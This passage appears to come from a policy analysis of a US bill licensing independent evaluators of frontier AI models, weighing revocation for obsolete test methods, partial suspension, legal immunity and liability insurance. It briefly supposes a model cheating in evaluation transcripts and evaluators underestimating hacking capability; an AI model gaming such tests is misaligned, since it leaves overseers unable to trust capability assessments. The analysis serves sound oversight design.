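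The Under Secretary could detect an outdated harness by ordering a second IVO to repeat an assessment. Suppose Larkfield reports that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the second IVO gets 70% with the same tasks and budget. If the transcripts show no cheating, Larkfield greatly underestimated what the model can do.

Even then, Larkfield might have used a modern method badly. The bill doesn't list ordinary incompetence as a ground for revocation, though the regulations could add it. The Under Secretary might also argue that an IVO that wrongly certified itself as qualified had broken its duties, which is another ground for revocation.

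The bill also refers to "the IVO's methods" without saying how many of them must be obsolete. Larkfield's network method might be useless for teams of agents but adequate for a single small model, while its biology method might work well for both. Larkfield would argue that its methods as a whole weren't obsolete, and the case could outlast several generations of models.

An evaluator might still have a chance to avoid revocation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence, and these rules could give it time to replace an old method first. General US administrative law also normally entitles a licence holder to written notice and a chance to comply before an agency starts revocation proceedings. But once the Under Secretary had made a formal finding of obsolescence, the bill would require revocation.

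### A method that several evaluators share

A change in technology that makes a test method obsolete affects every IVO that uses it. If five IVOs had relied on METR's task set in May 2026, when it could no longer measure the best models, a finding against one would have applied equally to the other four. The Under Secretary would have had to revoke all five licences or explain why some firms could keep using the same tasks.

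Revoking all five would leave very large developers without the licensed IVO that the bill requires them to retain. A developer that breaks this requirement risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the bill gives it no grace period to replace an IVO that loses its licence. The bill does allow for a shortage at the start, because the requirement first applies a year after the Under Secretary licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client. It has no similar rule for a later shortage.

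An Under Secretary in this position would probably avoid making the finding. Evaluators might realise this and choose the same methods as their competitors, since an official can punish one firm much more easily than the whole industry. A rule meant to encourage better methods could therefore make evaluators more alike.

The rule could also discourage honesty. An IVO that published a warning like METR's, that its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, would give the Under Secretary evidence for revoking its licence.

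New methods would carry risks, because an IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected. An evaluator that replaced a familiar test with a better but less proven one might worry that any early mistake would lose it the licence, and might wait for a competitor to try the new test first. The obsolescence ground gives evaluators a reason to update their tests, but they could reasonably fear a visible failure more than a finding of obsolescence, which officials are reluctant to make.

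### Earlier reports and immunity from lawsuits

The bill has no equivalent of the EU's rules on existing certificates. It would require licensed IVOs to file a supplemental report when an earlier finding no longer holds, but that duty might end with the licence. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, and the original IVO would have to keep its supporting materials for at least five years, which would help whoever repeated the work.

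Revocation wouldn't affect the IVO's legal immunity for past work either, because that immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it did the assessment. If its method became obsolete in March and the Under Secretary revoked the licence in September, the IVO would keep its immunity for assessments it did in between.

Without this protection, evaluators might refuse to assess the most dangerous models, because a single claim could bankrupt them. They would also have more reason to hide their weaknesses if a finding of obsolescence removed their immunity retroactively. But the protection makes it more important that the Under Secretary can use the licensing rules in practice.

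### Suspending one entry until the evaluator passes a re-test

An authority could instead suspend only the part of the scope that the obsolete method supports. In the example with five IVOs, all five would lose their entry for network attacks but could continue their biology work. Each would regain the network entry after passing a test with a new method.

If each evaluator took 10 examiner days, three examiners could re-test all five in about three and a half weeks once the evaluators had new methods ready. By contrast, the units of the Washington laboratory that were sound waited 31 months. An official would also find it easier to order a suspension that might last a month than a revocation that might close a firm, so the threat of suspension would be more believable.

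The official would also need less proof, because they would only have to show that the best models fell outside the range over which the evaluator had validated its method. They would not have to decide whether the whole firm was obsolete. An evaluator that itself reported the problem would lose only an entry it could no longer use properly.

The serious weakness of partial suspension, though, is that it can leave other faulty units working. In 2015 ANAB suspended only the Washington laboratory's DNA testing, and the other units carried on. If it had done the same with the firearms unit in 2021, fingerprint examiners who misjudged 42 of 45 cases might have continued working. When a fault comes from poor management or dishonesty, the authority should examine the other specialties before letting them continue, and sometimes suspend them too. An obsolete test is much less likely to indicate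 problems elsewhere in the firm.

A partial suspension could also leave a developer with nobody to assess its new model for hacking ability, if all five network teams were waiting for a re-test. The authority could let the evaluators report cautious findings in the meantime, such as a minimum level of ability, but it would be better off if they didn't all depend on the same method. The suspension would also need a time limit, like the EU's, so that an evaluator couldn't keep a suspended entry indefinitely.

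### Could insurers judge evaluators instead?

The AI Frontiers essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of IVOs. Its main objection to IVOs is that developers would usually choose and pay them, which gives the IVOs a reason to be lenient. An insurer that underestimated how dangerous a model was might have to pay for the damage with its own capital.

This could help with competence as well as independence. An insurer that doubted Larkfield's methods could stop accepting its reports without having to prove to a judge that the methods were obsolete. Insurers might also pay for more evaluations, which would give idle teams practice.

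However, an insurer would need competent evaluators too. A car insurer can learn which drivers are risky from large numbers of accidents, but an insurer of frontier AI would have very few catastrophes to learn from. It could collect premiums for years while relying on a poor evaluator and discover the mistake only after a disaster. It would have to hire its own specialists or choose among the same few firms a government would license, and it would have as much trouble as the government in telling good ones from bad.

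The size of the possible losses is another problem. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the worst cases could be far larger. An insurer pays no more than its policy limit or its capital allows, so it has less reason to pay for an evaluation that would distinguish a very bad outcome from an even worse one.

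Insurance would probably work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as damage from a faulty AI agent, where insurers could compare evaluators' predictions with actual claims. For catastrophic risks, insurers would need proficiency tests and up-to-date scopes almost as much as a government would.
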